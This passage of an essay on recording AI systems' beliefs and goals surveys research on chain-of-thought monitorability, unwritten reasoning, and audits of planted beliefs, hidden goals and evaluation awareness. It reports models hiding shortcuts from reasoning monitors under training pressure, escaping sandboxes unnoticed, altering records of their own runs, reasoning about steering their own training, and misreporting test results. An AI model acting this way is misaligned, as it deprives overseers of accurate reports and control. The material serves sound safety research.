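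A small experiment with another Qwen model suggests that this happens in practice. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations in the explanations lowered the FVE by 0.219, while replacing their topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. Yet about 90 percent of those names, numbers and quotations had no support in the text. Adding a reward for details that did appear in the text raised the share of supported details from 12 to 42 percent over 800 steps, and the FVE did not fall. Training can therefore make explanations more truthful without worsening reconstruction, but truth has to be rewarded separately. This reward only covered details that could be checked against the text, and no comparable check exists for claims about what the model intends.

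The math tests also raise the doubt that an explanation might come from a good guess about the prompt and the answer. The real explanations gave no better reconstructions than text invented from such a guess. For the Qwen system, the researchers also compared reconstructions with a fixed vector, the average activation on these problems. The fixed vector was closer to the true activation on 29 of the 39 easier problems that Qwen solved. Much of this failure came from a constant error, and after the researchers corrected for it, most reconstructions did better than the fixed vector. Even so, the systems were too imprecise to show that an explanation had captured the individual steps of a calculation.

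A more direct approach is to assess each claim separately. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts a claim as faithful only if it is true of the activation and grounded in it. It also compares the original reconstructor with one that was not trained alongside the verbalizer, which should make it easier to detect a code that only the verbalizer and the original reconstructor share. But this standard still concerns only what the activation contains, so a claim that meets it would satisfy Harding's information condition but might not describe anything the model goes on to use, as the use condition requires.

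Reconstruction is especially weak evidence about attitudes. Suppose the difference between planning to deceive a user and noticing a deceptive passage accounts for 1 percent of the variation in a model's activations. An explanation that ignored this difference would lose at most about 0.01 in FVE, and a system with an FVE of 0.7 already leaves 30 percent of the variation unexplained. The difference could still strongly affect what the model does, as small components did in the J-lens experiments.

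## Using what the system itself says it is thinking

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often expresses attitudes as well as propositions. For example, a coding agent might write, "I need the tests to pass. The bug is probably in the date parser. Suppose the server uses a different time zone." A reader could log a goal, a judgment with fairly high credence and a supposition without looking at the model's activations. Chalmers calls such text "pre-interpreted" and thinks that, in the best case, a chain of thought could serve as a kind of thought log.

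The chain of thought is also part of how the model reaches its answer, since a model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. A sentence in a chain of thought is therefore more likely to meet the use condition than a description that another model writes afterwards.

Developers already use this text for oversight, typically by having one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a test reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to detect sabotage, with a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1.5 percent of harmless cases. It caught 54 percent of the sabotage from actions alone and 99 percent when it could also read the reasoning. The gain depends on the reasoning being informative, and Chalmers says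 that a chain of thought can be unfaithful or incomplete, and that many systems don't use one.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Chalmers cites a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, the prompt contained several example questions whose correct answer was always (A). This made models more likely to choose (A) on a new question, but their explanations gave other reasons for the choice and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. A reason log based on those explanations would link the answer to the wrong causes.

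*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores a model's written reasoning on legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. It treats faithfulness as a separate question. If a model has memorized the answer to a well-known problem and then writes out a complete derivation, the text could score well on both even though the derivation played no part in producing the answer.

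If a model does worse without its written reasoning, that doesn't show the reasoning was faithful, because extra text can help a model whatever its content. In the Astra study, the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt and required an immediate answer. Accuracy on competition math rose by about 12 percentage points from a baseline of 77 percent. The numbers contained no hints, so they probably helped by giving the model more positions at which to compute. Removing a chain of thought takes away those positions along with its content. A more informative test would be to change one step, such as a 17 to a 19, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

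### Reasoning that a model does not write down

AISI tests how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models that AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

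The Astra study covers a wider range of tasks and arrives at a similar but very uncertain figure. It estimates the 50 percent time horizon, the human working time at which the model succeeds on half the tasks. Astra solved so many of the available tasks that the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, which the researchers did not trust. They added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, assumed that Astra would fail them all, and got 18.7 minutes. With that assumption, the fitted chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is approximately

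$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/18.7)^{0.55}}$$

This gives 80 percent for tasks of about a minute and a half and 34 percent for tasks of an hour. The researchers' best guess for the horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with their earlier estimate of 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, but some individual results are clear. On a task that required up to ten lookups in a row, each depending on the one before, GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent and Astra scored 100 percent. Astra must have carried the intermediate results in its activations in some form, and a log based on its text would not include them.

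OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity after pretraining improves a model's reasoning without a chain of thought, and so do some changes in architecture. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is lower for better predictions. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. If this link holds, the chain of thought will become a less complete record of a model's reasoning as developers improve their models in the ordinary way.

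Some models use a looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared models that looped four and eight times on eight tasks. Changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in the length of the written reasoning. A long chain of thought therefore doesn't guarantee that the text is as informative as it was before the extra looping.

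None of these results shows how often models leave out reasoning when they are free to write it. A model that can do ten lookups silently may still write them down. OpenAI therefore calls the ability to reason without writing an imperfect proxy for monitorability.

### Control over the text

A model might also leave something out deliberately. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether models could do this when told to. Each benchmark problem came with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid a certain keyword or use only lowercase letters. Among the 13 models tested, current frontier models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 36.1 percent. GPT-5.2 used the word "XOR"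 after being told not to, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and still failed to comply.

These results were reassuring, but they already look dated. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control, which nobody knew at its release because the test didn't exist yet. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content, although they still struggle to keep omitting it when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The effect of reinforcement learning is also less clear than it seemed. In the March study, control fell by more than a factor of ten while a small model trained on math, whereas OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase control. The difference may come from what the models were learning to do.

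AISI's test used explicit instructions, and its report gives no figures for how often models omit things without being told to. However, OpenAI's evaluations show a loss in practice, which the company, quoted in The Stack, describes as a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for Astra compared with previous models. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, measures monitorability as the share of bad cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. By that measure, the sabotage monitor above would score about 0.98 with the reasoning and 0.53 without it.

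Another AISI experiment tested a monitor that had access only to models' actions. Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, even with its safeguards switched off. Counting all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

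Written reasoning can still expose misconduct in capable models. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to alter records of their own runs, and according to 凤凰网科技, their reasoning remained transparent when they did.

### Answers without a chain of thought

Chalmers's third limit is that a chain of thought is useful only for systems that reason with one. If we generate one for another system, he writes, it "will play no role in the system", so there is little reason to expect it to reflect what the system did. Some readers found this confused, because an ordinary language model can reason in writing when prompted to. Others replied that Chalmers had in mind systems such as AlphaGo, the Go program, and language models that answer immediately and explain their answers afterwards.

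The same language model can use a chain of thought for one question and not for the next, so the critics are right that the limit doesn't divide models into two fixed kinds, although Chalmers's wording rather suggests that it does. The defenders are right, though, that an explanation given after an answer can't have helped to produce it. If a language model explained AlphaGo's move 37, its account would come from general knowledge of Go, not from AlphaGo's computations.

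A model explaining its own answer is in a somewhat better position because attention gives it access to activations from earlier in the text, though it may not use them well. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, then said it had used the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph instead showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, so a mechanism log based on the model's explanation would have been wrong.

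### Why grading the text spoils it

A chain of thought is better evidence if training does not reward the model for what it says there. Suppose a shortcut earns a score of 1, an honest attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a developer subtracts a penalty *λ* whenever the written reasoning mentions the shortcut:

| What the model does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | *q* |
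| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 − *λ* |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 |

The penalty makes an honest attempt better than an open shortcut if *q* is greater than 1 − *λ*. But a silent shortcut is better than both unless the honest attempt is certain to succeed, and raising the penalty doesn't change that.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

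The 61 percent fall is in vocabulary, and the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed may have fallen much less. Suppose there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the model mentioned 888 of them. If the total grew by 26 percent, like the signs in the solutions, there would be 1,260 at the end. The model would mention about 801 of these, 10 percent fewer than before, while the number it didn't mention would rise from 112 to 459. On these assumptions, most of the fall in vocabulary came from discussing shortcuts in fewer or different words. A monitor that searched for the usual terms would miss many shortcuts that a careful reader could still find.

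Developers can affect a model's reasoning without grading it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that rewarding final answers for looking good may also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Developers may also read the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. Repeating this over many runs may select for models whose reasoning doesn't reveal such flaws.

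OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The damage from such grading probably depends on how strong the training pressure is and how directly it targets the content of the reasoning.

Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way to reward a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. The method needs no labels and no monitor that the model could learn to fool. They tested it on three model organisms whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had rewarded evading a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. This would make a log more useful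 for predicting actions, but it is less clear that it would help identify the reasons for them. In Turpin's experiment, an explanation that ended in "so the answer is (A)" would predict the output perfectly and still leave out why the model chose (A).

### Goals that appear in the reasoning

Reading a model's text can suggest a goal that nobody had thought to test for. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes reasoned during training about how its actions could affect later models. This reasoning would have been hard to detect from the model's actions alone, because a model may take the same action to finish a task as to influence its own training.

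OpenAI's model sometimes avoided behavior that training could reinforce, and sometimes wrote requests for the developers to exclude an output from training. In other cases it reasoned about what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

Those last cases show why a log can't treat every such passage as a goal. "Training may reinforce this" is a judgment, and it supports an entry about what the model wants only if it affects what the model does. A natural next step would be to test for that effect by changing what the model believes, as Højmark and colleagues did for reward-seeking. If a model avoids an action to protect its future goals, it should be less inclined to avoid it once it believes that nobody will train on the result. The written reasoning supplies the hypothesis for this test, which is often the hardest part.

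### Asking a model about its own state

We could ask a model whether it has a goal instead of waiting for it to mention one. But models learn from a lot of text in which people describe their own minds, so they can give a plausible answer without examining their internal states. To check an answer, we need to know what state the model is in.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can report their internal states by inserting known states into them. Lindsey added the vector for a concept to a model's activations, told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. The most capable models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept, but they failed more often than not.

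Naming the concept is weak evidence of self-knowledge. If the vector represents bread, adding it makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question is. A report of an unusual thought is stronger evidence if the model gives it before writing anything related to bread, because it can't have inferred the thought from its own words. But the vector might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. A researcher can check this by leaving the vector in place and asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no".

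The rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of success. Let *π* be the share of cases in which the state is present, *s* the chance that the model reports it when it is, and *f* the chance that the model reports it when it isn't. The probability that a report is correct is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose that *s* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.1. In an experiment with injections in half the trials, 75 percent of the reports would be correct. If the state occurred in only 1 percent of ordinary conversations, about 3 percent of the same model's reports would be correct. The false alarm rate *f* would have to fall to about 0.001 to bring that back to 75 percent. A model that rarely detects its own states could therefore be useful for a log if it almost never reports a state that isn't there.

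For states that arise naturally, a researcher can ask a second model the same question about the first model's state, giving it the same text but not the first model's activations. If the second model does equally well, the first model's answers may be only good guesses from the text. If the first model does better, it might be reading its own state, or it might just be better at predicting models like itself. The researcher could then change the first model's activations while keeping the text the same. Answers that depend on the internal state should change with it, while guesses from the text would not.

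Even a model that can read its own states may not report them truthfully. A model trying to hide a goal would gain more from a false report if its overseers trusted its answers.

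## How to tell whether a log is right

Suppose an AI agent is about to delete a folder of old customer records, and its thought log contains the entry "believes that the backup is complete, credence 0.9". A supervisor who trusts the entry will let the agent continue, and if the entry is wrong, the company may lose the records. Every method of producing such entries makes mistakes, so the supervisor needs a way to check the log.

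### What a correct log would have to do

An entry should be true, meaning that the agent has the recorded belief with roughly the recorded credence. The log should also include everything important, such as a suspicion that some of the copied files are corrupted. It should name the right attitude, because an agent can assume that the backup is complete so that it can continue its work, without believing it. The entries should help researchers predict what the agent will do in new situations, such as whether it will stop if it learns that the backup server lost power. If researchers change the state that an entry describes, the agent's behavior should change to match.

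Researchers can already measure prediction in any model they can rerun on a different prompt. With access to the weights, they can also test edits, as long as they compare each edit with an unrelated one of the same size. They can measure truth only where they know the answer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, for example, uses a story and a marketplace scene that a program generates from fixed templates, so the researchers can calculate what each activation contains. Researchers can measure coverage only against a list of things they planted, because nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's attitudes. No general measure exists for the choice of attitude.

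Some tests use known answers that researchers don't have to plant. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used facts that would help a model predict text but that it reports poorly, such as a blogger's age or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the small model Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model could not get by rereading the text. This test works less well for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions had little to add.

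The criteria can also conflict. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded an autoencoder for accurate claims throughout its training, it made fewer false claims, but apparently because its descriptions became vaguer. One test passage announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary autoencoder placed the event at Loyola Chicago, while the one with the extra reward described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for a short final phase of training improved accuracy with much less vagueness. A developer who judged a log only by its share of true entries would favor vague entries like "believes something about files".

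### Beliefs that researchers plant

The most direct test of a log's truth is to give a model a belief and check whether the log contains it. But researchers first have to establish that the model really acquired the belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each one, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that treated it as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried asserting the fact in the prompt and editing the weights directly.

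They measured the depth of a belief in three ways, which the false fact that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F illustrates:

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. The researchers asked for code for a smart oven, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.
- *Robustness* is whether the belief survives scrutiny. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the fact over four turns.
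- *Internal representation* is whether a truth probe classifies the implanted statement as true and the original one as false.

Direct editing did poorly. Prompting and document training both led the model to use most of the facts in related tasks, and both usually passed the ordinary truth probe. Under scrutiny, however, prompted models often gave up the fact, while most document-trained ones kept it. Similarly, models told to *pretend* that a fact was true gave the expected answers to direct questions but did badly once the researchers also asked them to scrutinize their reasoning.

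This is a serious problem for any log that relies on an ordinary truth probe. The probe gave the same reading for the prompted model and the document-trained one, so the log would contain "believes that bakers bake cakes at 450°F" for both. A supervisor would want different entries, because the prompted model was mostly going along with its instructions.

A stricter probe did better. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe on all but one of the 60 to classify the remaining one. It detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones implanted by document training, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

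Even where this probe succeeds, it may not be detecting disbelief. The researchers found that one such probe responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and partly to how normal the content was. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have picked up their style. Its response to hypotheticals raises the possibility that the model partly treats an implanted fact as a supposition. That would call for a different log entry, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the model does this.

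Planted beliefs can also be too easy to find. Training a model on thousands of documents about one subject makes it bring up that subject where it isn't relevant. A model trained on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this effect by mixing in web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix, but some of it remained. A logger that finds a planted belief might therefore miss an equally firm belief acquired in ordinary training.

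Attempts to plant a behavior in a model can also fail altogether. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models that have hidden behaviors, for comparing auditing methods. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of these models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. If a logger found no hidden behavior in one of the other six, it would be hard to call that a mistake.

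### A goal that researchers plant

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published an experiment in which they gave a model a hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the model as a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained in two stages. It first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. *AuditBench* reports that three of four human teams found the hidden goal in the original experiment.

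Automated auditors later succeeded with a sparse autoencoder, but only if its training data included the documents about the invented study. The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a complicated way of searching those documents. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text in the 2026 rerun. They gave an auditing agent different combinations of tools and counted a win if its report established that the model knew of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

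According to Anthropic, auditing agents with natural language autoencoders and no access to the planted model's training data won between 12 and 15 percent of the time. Without these autoencoders, agents won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not help, with or without access to the training data. They revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the habits. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found a description of the model's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases".

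This is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed about six times out of seven. Repeating the audit would help. If each run succeeded independently with probability 0.13, the chance of at least one success in ten runs would be

$$1-(1-0.13)^{10}\approx 0.75$$

compared with about 0.26 at a success rate of 3 percent. Someone would then have to pick out the correct report from the ten without knowing the answer.

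The auditors also had an advantage that they would lack in a real audit. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained autoencoders at a later layer, the output often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor with a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and trying several would multiply the work.

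The natural language autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that the auditors found. They mostly helped the auditors connect a behavior they had already seen to its cause.

Under the scoring, a report could also win by showing that the model *knew* what reward models favor, which is a belief and not the "hidden goal" itself. Someone can know what an examiner likes without caring about the grade. The model's behavior makes the goal plausible, but to log "wants high scores from reward models", researchers would also need to change the model's beliefs about what earns a high score and see whether its behavior changes to match, as Højmark and colleagues did for o3.

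### Shifts in a belief that nobody can observe

Researchers can't plant every state they care about. They especially want to detect evaluation awareness, where a model represents that it is being tested, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Nobody knows how much credence a production model gives to being tested, but researchers can do things that should raise or lower that credence and check whether a readout moves in the expected direction.

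Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6. From each transcript they chose 50 random tokens in the model's responses, produced a natural language description of the activation at each, and had a grader look for signs of evaluation awareness. If any of the 50 descriptions showed it, they flagged the whole transcript. They then tried three manipulations:

- *Comparing tests with real use.* They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of these 10, the model never mentioned being tested. As a control, they looked at 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of the coding tool Claude Code and flagged 2.
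- *Steering.* They added or subtracted a vector computed from a prompt that told the model it was undergoing testing. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, adding it raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share.
- *Making tests more realistic.* They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary requests. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The share stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

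Together these results make it likely that the readout depends on something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld object that it need not be a belief, because a state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the manipulations in the same way. The two flagged control transcripts illustrate the difficulty. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, in which the model was representing the concept of a test but presumably didn't believe that it was taking one.

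A better test would use requests whose appearance differs from what the system is likely to believe about them. In one case, a student working through old exam papers sends genuine questions that look exactly like a benchmark. In another, an ordinary-looking request comes with good evidence that it is part of an evaluation. A readout that tracks the system's belief that it is being evaluated should be higher in the second case, while one that tracks exam-like formatting should be higher in the first.

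Even if the state is a credence, the experiments show only whether it rises or falls, because any readout that rises with credence would pass all three manipulations. If researchers flag 10 percent of transcripts on one evaluation and 20 percent on another, the model's average credence that it is being tested might be 0.3 on the first and 0.4 on the second, or 0.8 and 0.95. To check calibration, researchers would need a separate measure of the credence, which they don't have.

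The rule for flagging makes the percentages harder still to interpret. If the grader wrongly flags each description with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript is

$$1-(1-e)^{50}$$

If researchers read 50 tokens per transcript, an error rate of 0.1 percent per token would produce at least one error in about 5 percent of transcripts, and an error rate of 1 percent would do so in about 39 percent. Reading 100 tokens instead would raise the latter figure to 63 percent without any change in the model. These figures would be lower if errors tended to occur together in the same transcripts, but they would still depend on how many tokens the researchers chose to read.

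Small differences in error rates therefore matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26 percent of problems, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. If the error rate per token were 0.6 percent on benchmark problems, errors alone would produce the 26 percent. The grader agreed with human judgments on 97 percent of 186 descriptions, which is good but can't rule out an error rate this small. Steering is better evidence here because it changed the readout while the prompts stayed the same. But the steering vector came from a prompt about testing, so it may have put the concept of testing directly into the activations.

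The rule can also miss awareness. On the test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the readouts showed awareness less often than the model mentioned being tested. The mention was a small part of a long response, and even the activations right next to it didn't produce descriptions of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A log entry could reasonably record "more signs of evaluation awareness than in ordinary use", but it should not report the 26 percent as a credence of 0.26.

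### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Readers can test a log by prediction without knowing the model's true state. An entry that gives the right reason for an action should help a reader predict what the model would do if that reason were absent. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behavior that arose naturally. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program with a random-number function, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

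The researchers collected many such cases, gave another model the transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to estimate how likely the change was to affect the behavior. Some predictors could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all predicted no better with any of these tools than from the transcript alone.

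The predictors did use the tools' readouts. Some readouts helped, for example by revealing an association the model had memorized, but others misled the predictors about as often. The readouts usually contained both the thing the researchers proposed to change and the behavior in question, but almost never connected the two. When a change did affect the behavior, the autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases. In Chalmers's terms, the tools supplied entries for a plain log but not the links that reason logging would add.

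Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They gave a model 30 questions with a mark beside the correct option, followed by one with the mark beside a wrong option. If the model answered that last question incorrectly, the task was to tell from its activations whether the mark was responsible. Neither better autoencoders nor training beyond the early stages improved performance on this task. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. This is plausible because activations come from a single run, while the model's response to a different prompt depends on all the weights.

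Such readouts may still be true, since an entry can be true and add nothing to what an attentive reader could infer from the transcript. The predictors were also not allowed to steer the model or change its activations, because doing so might have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the audit of the planted goal. The same kinds of tools had helped in such audits, where training had implanted an unusual behavior, but that success did not carry over to ordinary behaviors.

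### Belief, acceptance and fragmented belief

Friedman and Duede think that problems of this kind come from looking for attitudes in the wrong place. Researchers typically list the features of a belief, look for an internal state that has them, and conclude that the state is a belief. But acceptance shares most of these features. An accepted proposition also affects what a system does, can appear in many domains, and has to fit reasonably well with other accepted propositions. Acceptance depends on the stakes and belief depends on the evidence, so researchers have to vary both to tell the two apart, as with the lawyer who accepts that a client is innocent.

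They make a similar argument about fragmented belief, in which different beliefs guide behavior in different situations, as with the man whose office had moved. One of Slocum and colleagues' models seems to have fragmented beliefs. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. If researchers applied a probe only to physics problems, its reading would support the entry "believes that gravity follows an inverse cube law" but would not show that the entry was wrong in other situations.

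Friedman and Duede propose starting from behavior. They treat a language model as a participant in conversations and suggest varying its training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools available, and the earlier conversation it can draw on. The tests should be severe, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. In one of their examples, a 2025 experiment, Geng and colleagues asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated such questions or read about them, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that this finding is useful regardless of whether the models have beliefs.

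They also borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Scientists had studied how certain electric fish respond to signals that reach the whole body. The scientists learned only by watching the fish hunt that signals from prey reach a much smaller area. When they tested signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

A defender of internal methods can accept nearly all of this, including the fish example, in which watching behavior led scientists to a mechanism inside the animal. Researchers do need to vary the context, but they can read activations as well as observe behavior in each one. Friedman and Duede say that work on internal mechanisms may produce important results. They also acknowledge a weakness in behavioral evidence, which is that a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. A test isn't severe if the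 model can detect it and adjust its behavior. The evidence from Opus 4.6 makes this more than a theoretical worry, and it came from activations in transcripts that mostly didn't mention testing.

So far the evidence favors Friedman and Duede on method, because scrutinizing behavior exposed the shallow beliefs that had passed an ordinary probe. But it doesn't support giving up on internal states, because scrutiny alone doesn't show a supervisor what to look for while the agent is working.

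Researchers could combine the two approaches using the agent that is about to delete a folder. They would need a readout, such as a probe, that gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far the agent takes the backup to be complete. They would then vary two things. The evidence is either a status page showing that every file was copied or a report that the server lost power halfway through. The stakes depend on whether the folder holds temporary files that are easy to replace or the only other copy of the customer records. The ideal results would be:

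| Evidence for the backup | Stakes | Reading, if it tracks belief | Reading, if it tracks acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Good | High | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Poor | Low | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Poor | High | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For belief, better evidence raises the average reading by 0.8 and the stakes make no difference. For acceptance, lower stakes raise the average by 0.8 and the evidence makes no difference. Real results would probably fall somewhere between, and the sizes of the two effects would show how much the state resembles each attitude.

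The agent's decision to delete the folder can't replace the reading because, like the choice to carry an umbrella, it also depends on what the agent stands to lose. If deleting the folder gains 1 when the backup is complete, an agent with a credence of 0.9 that it is complete should delete the folder only if the loss from an incomplete backup is less than 9. The agent may therefore refuse to delete the customer records, where the loss could be larger, even though its belief hasn't changed.

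To see what the agent believes apart from this decision, the researchers could add a second task in which a colleague asks which servers finished their backups last night. Nothing important depends on the answer, so an honest agent has no practical reason to assume anything. The researchers could then edit the internal state toward "the backup is not complete". If the state is a belief, both the agent's answer and its willingness to delete the folder should change. If it is an acceptance tied to the deletion, only the willingness to delete should change. An unrelated edit of the same size would show whether the first edit had merely disrupted the agent.

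The same setup could detect fragmentation. The researchers would mention the power failure only in the colleague's message, then see whether the agent took it into account when it returned to the folder. An agent with fragmented beliefs might tell the colleague that the backup had failed and then delete the customer records anyway. Acceptance wouldn't easily explain this behavior, because the stakes are high.

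Before trusting the results, the researchers should try the method on a model that learned a fact from synthetic documents and on one that only pretends to believe the same fact. They would also have to watch for evaluation awareness. A story about the last copy of a company's records sounds more like a safety test than one about temporary files, so the reading might fall only because the agent no longer took the scenario seriously.

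## Whether there is one correct log to find

The backup experiment can show that a readout tracks belief only if the agent believes one thing about the backup rather than another. Several arguments cast doubt on whether it does. Some imply that the facts about a system fit more than one log equally well, and others that a log should record something other than beliefs and desires.

### Two logs that fit the same facts

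In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist naturally translates this as "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", since those are present whenever a rabbit is. To decide between the two, the linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before. But the linguist would first have to know which local expression means "the same as", and someone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate that expression as "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible.

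Davidson found similar freedom in assigning beliefs. If a man watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, he may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for boats that other people call ketches. A coding agent that skips half its tests and then reports "the tests passed" can also be interpreted in two ways. It may believe that the skipped tests ran, or it may mean only that no test failed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* states the general conclusion that no single way of assigning meanings and beliefs to someone is the correct one.

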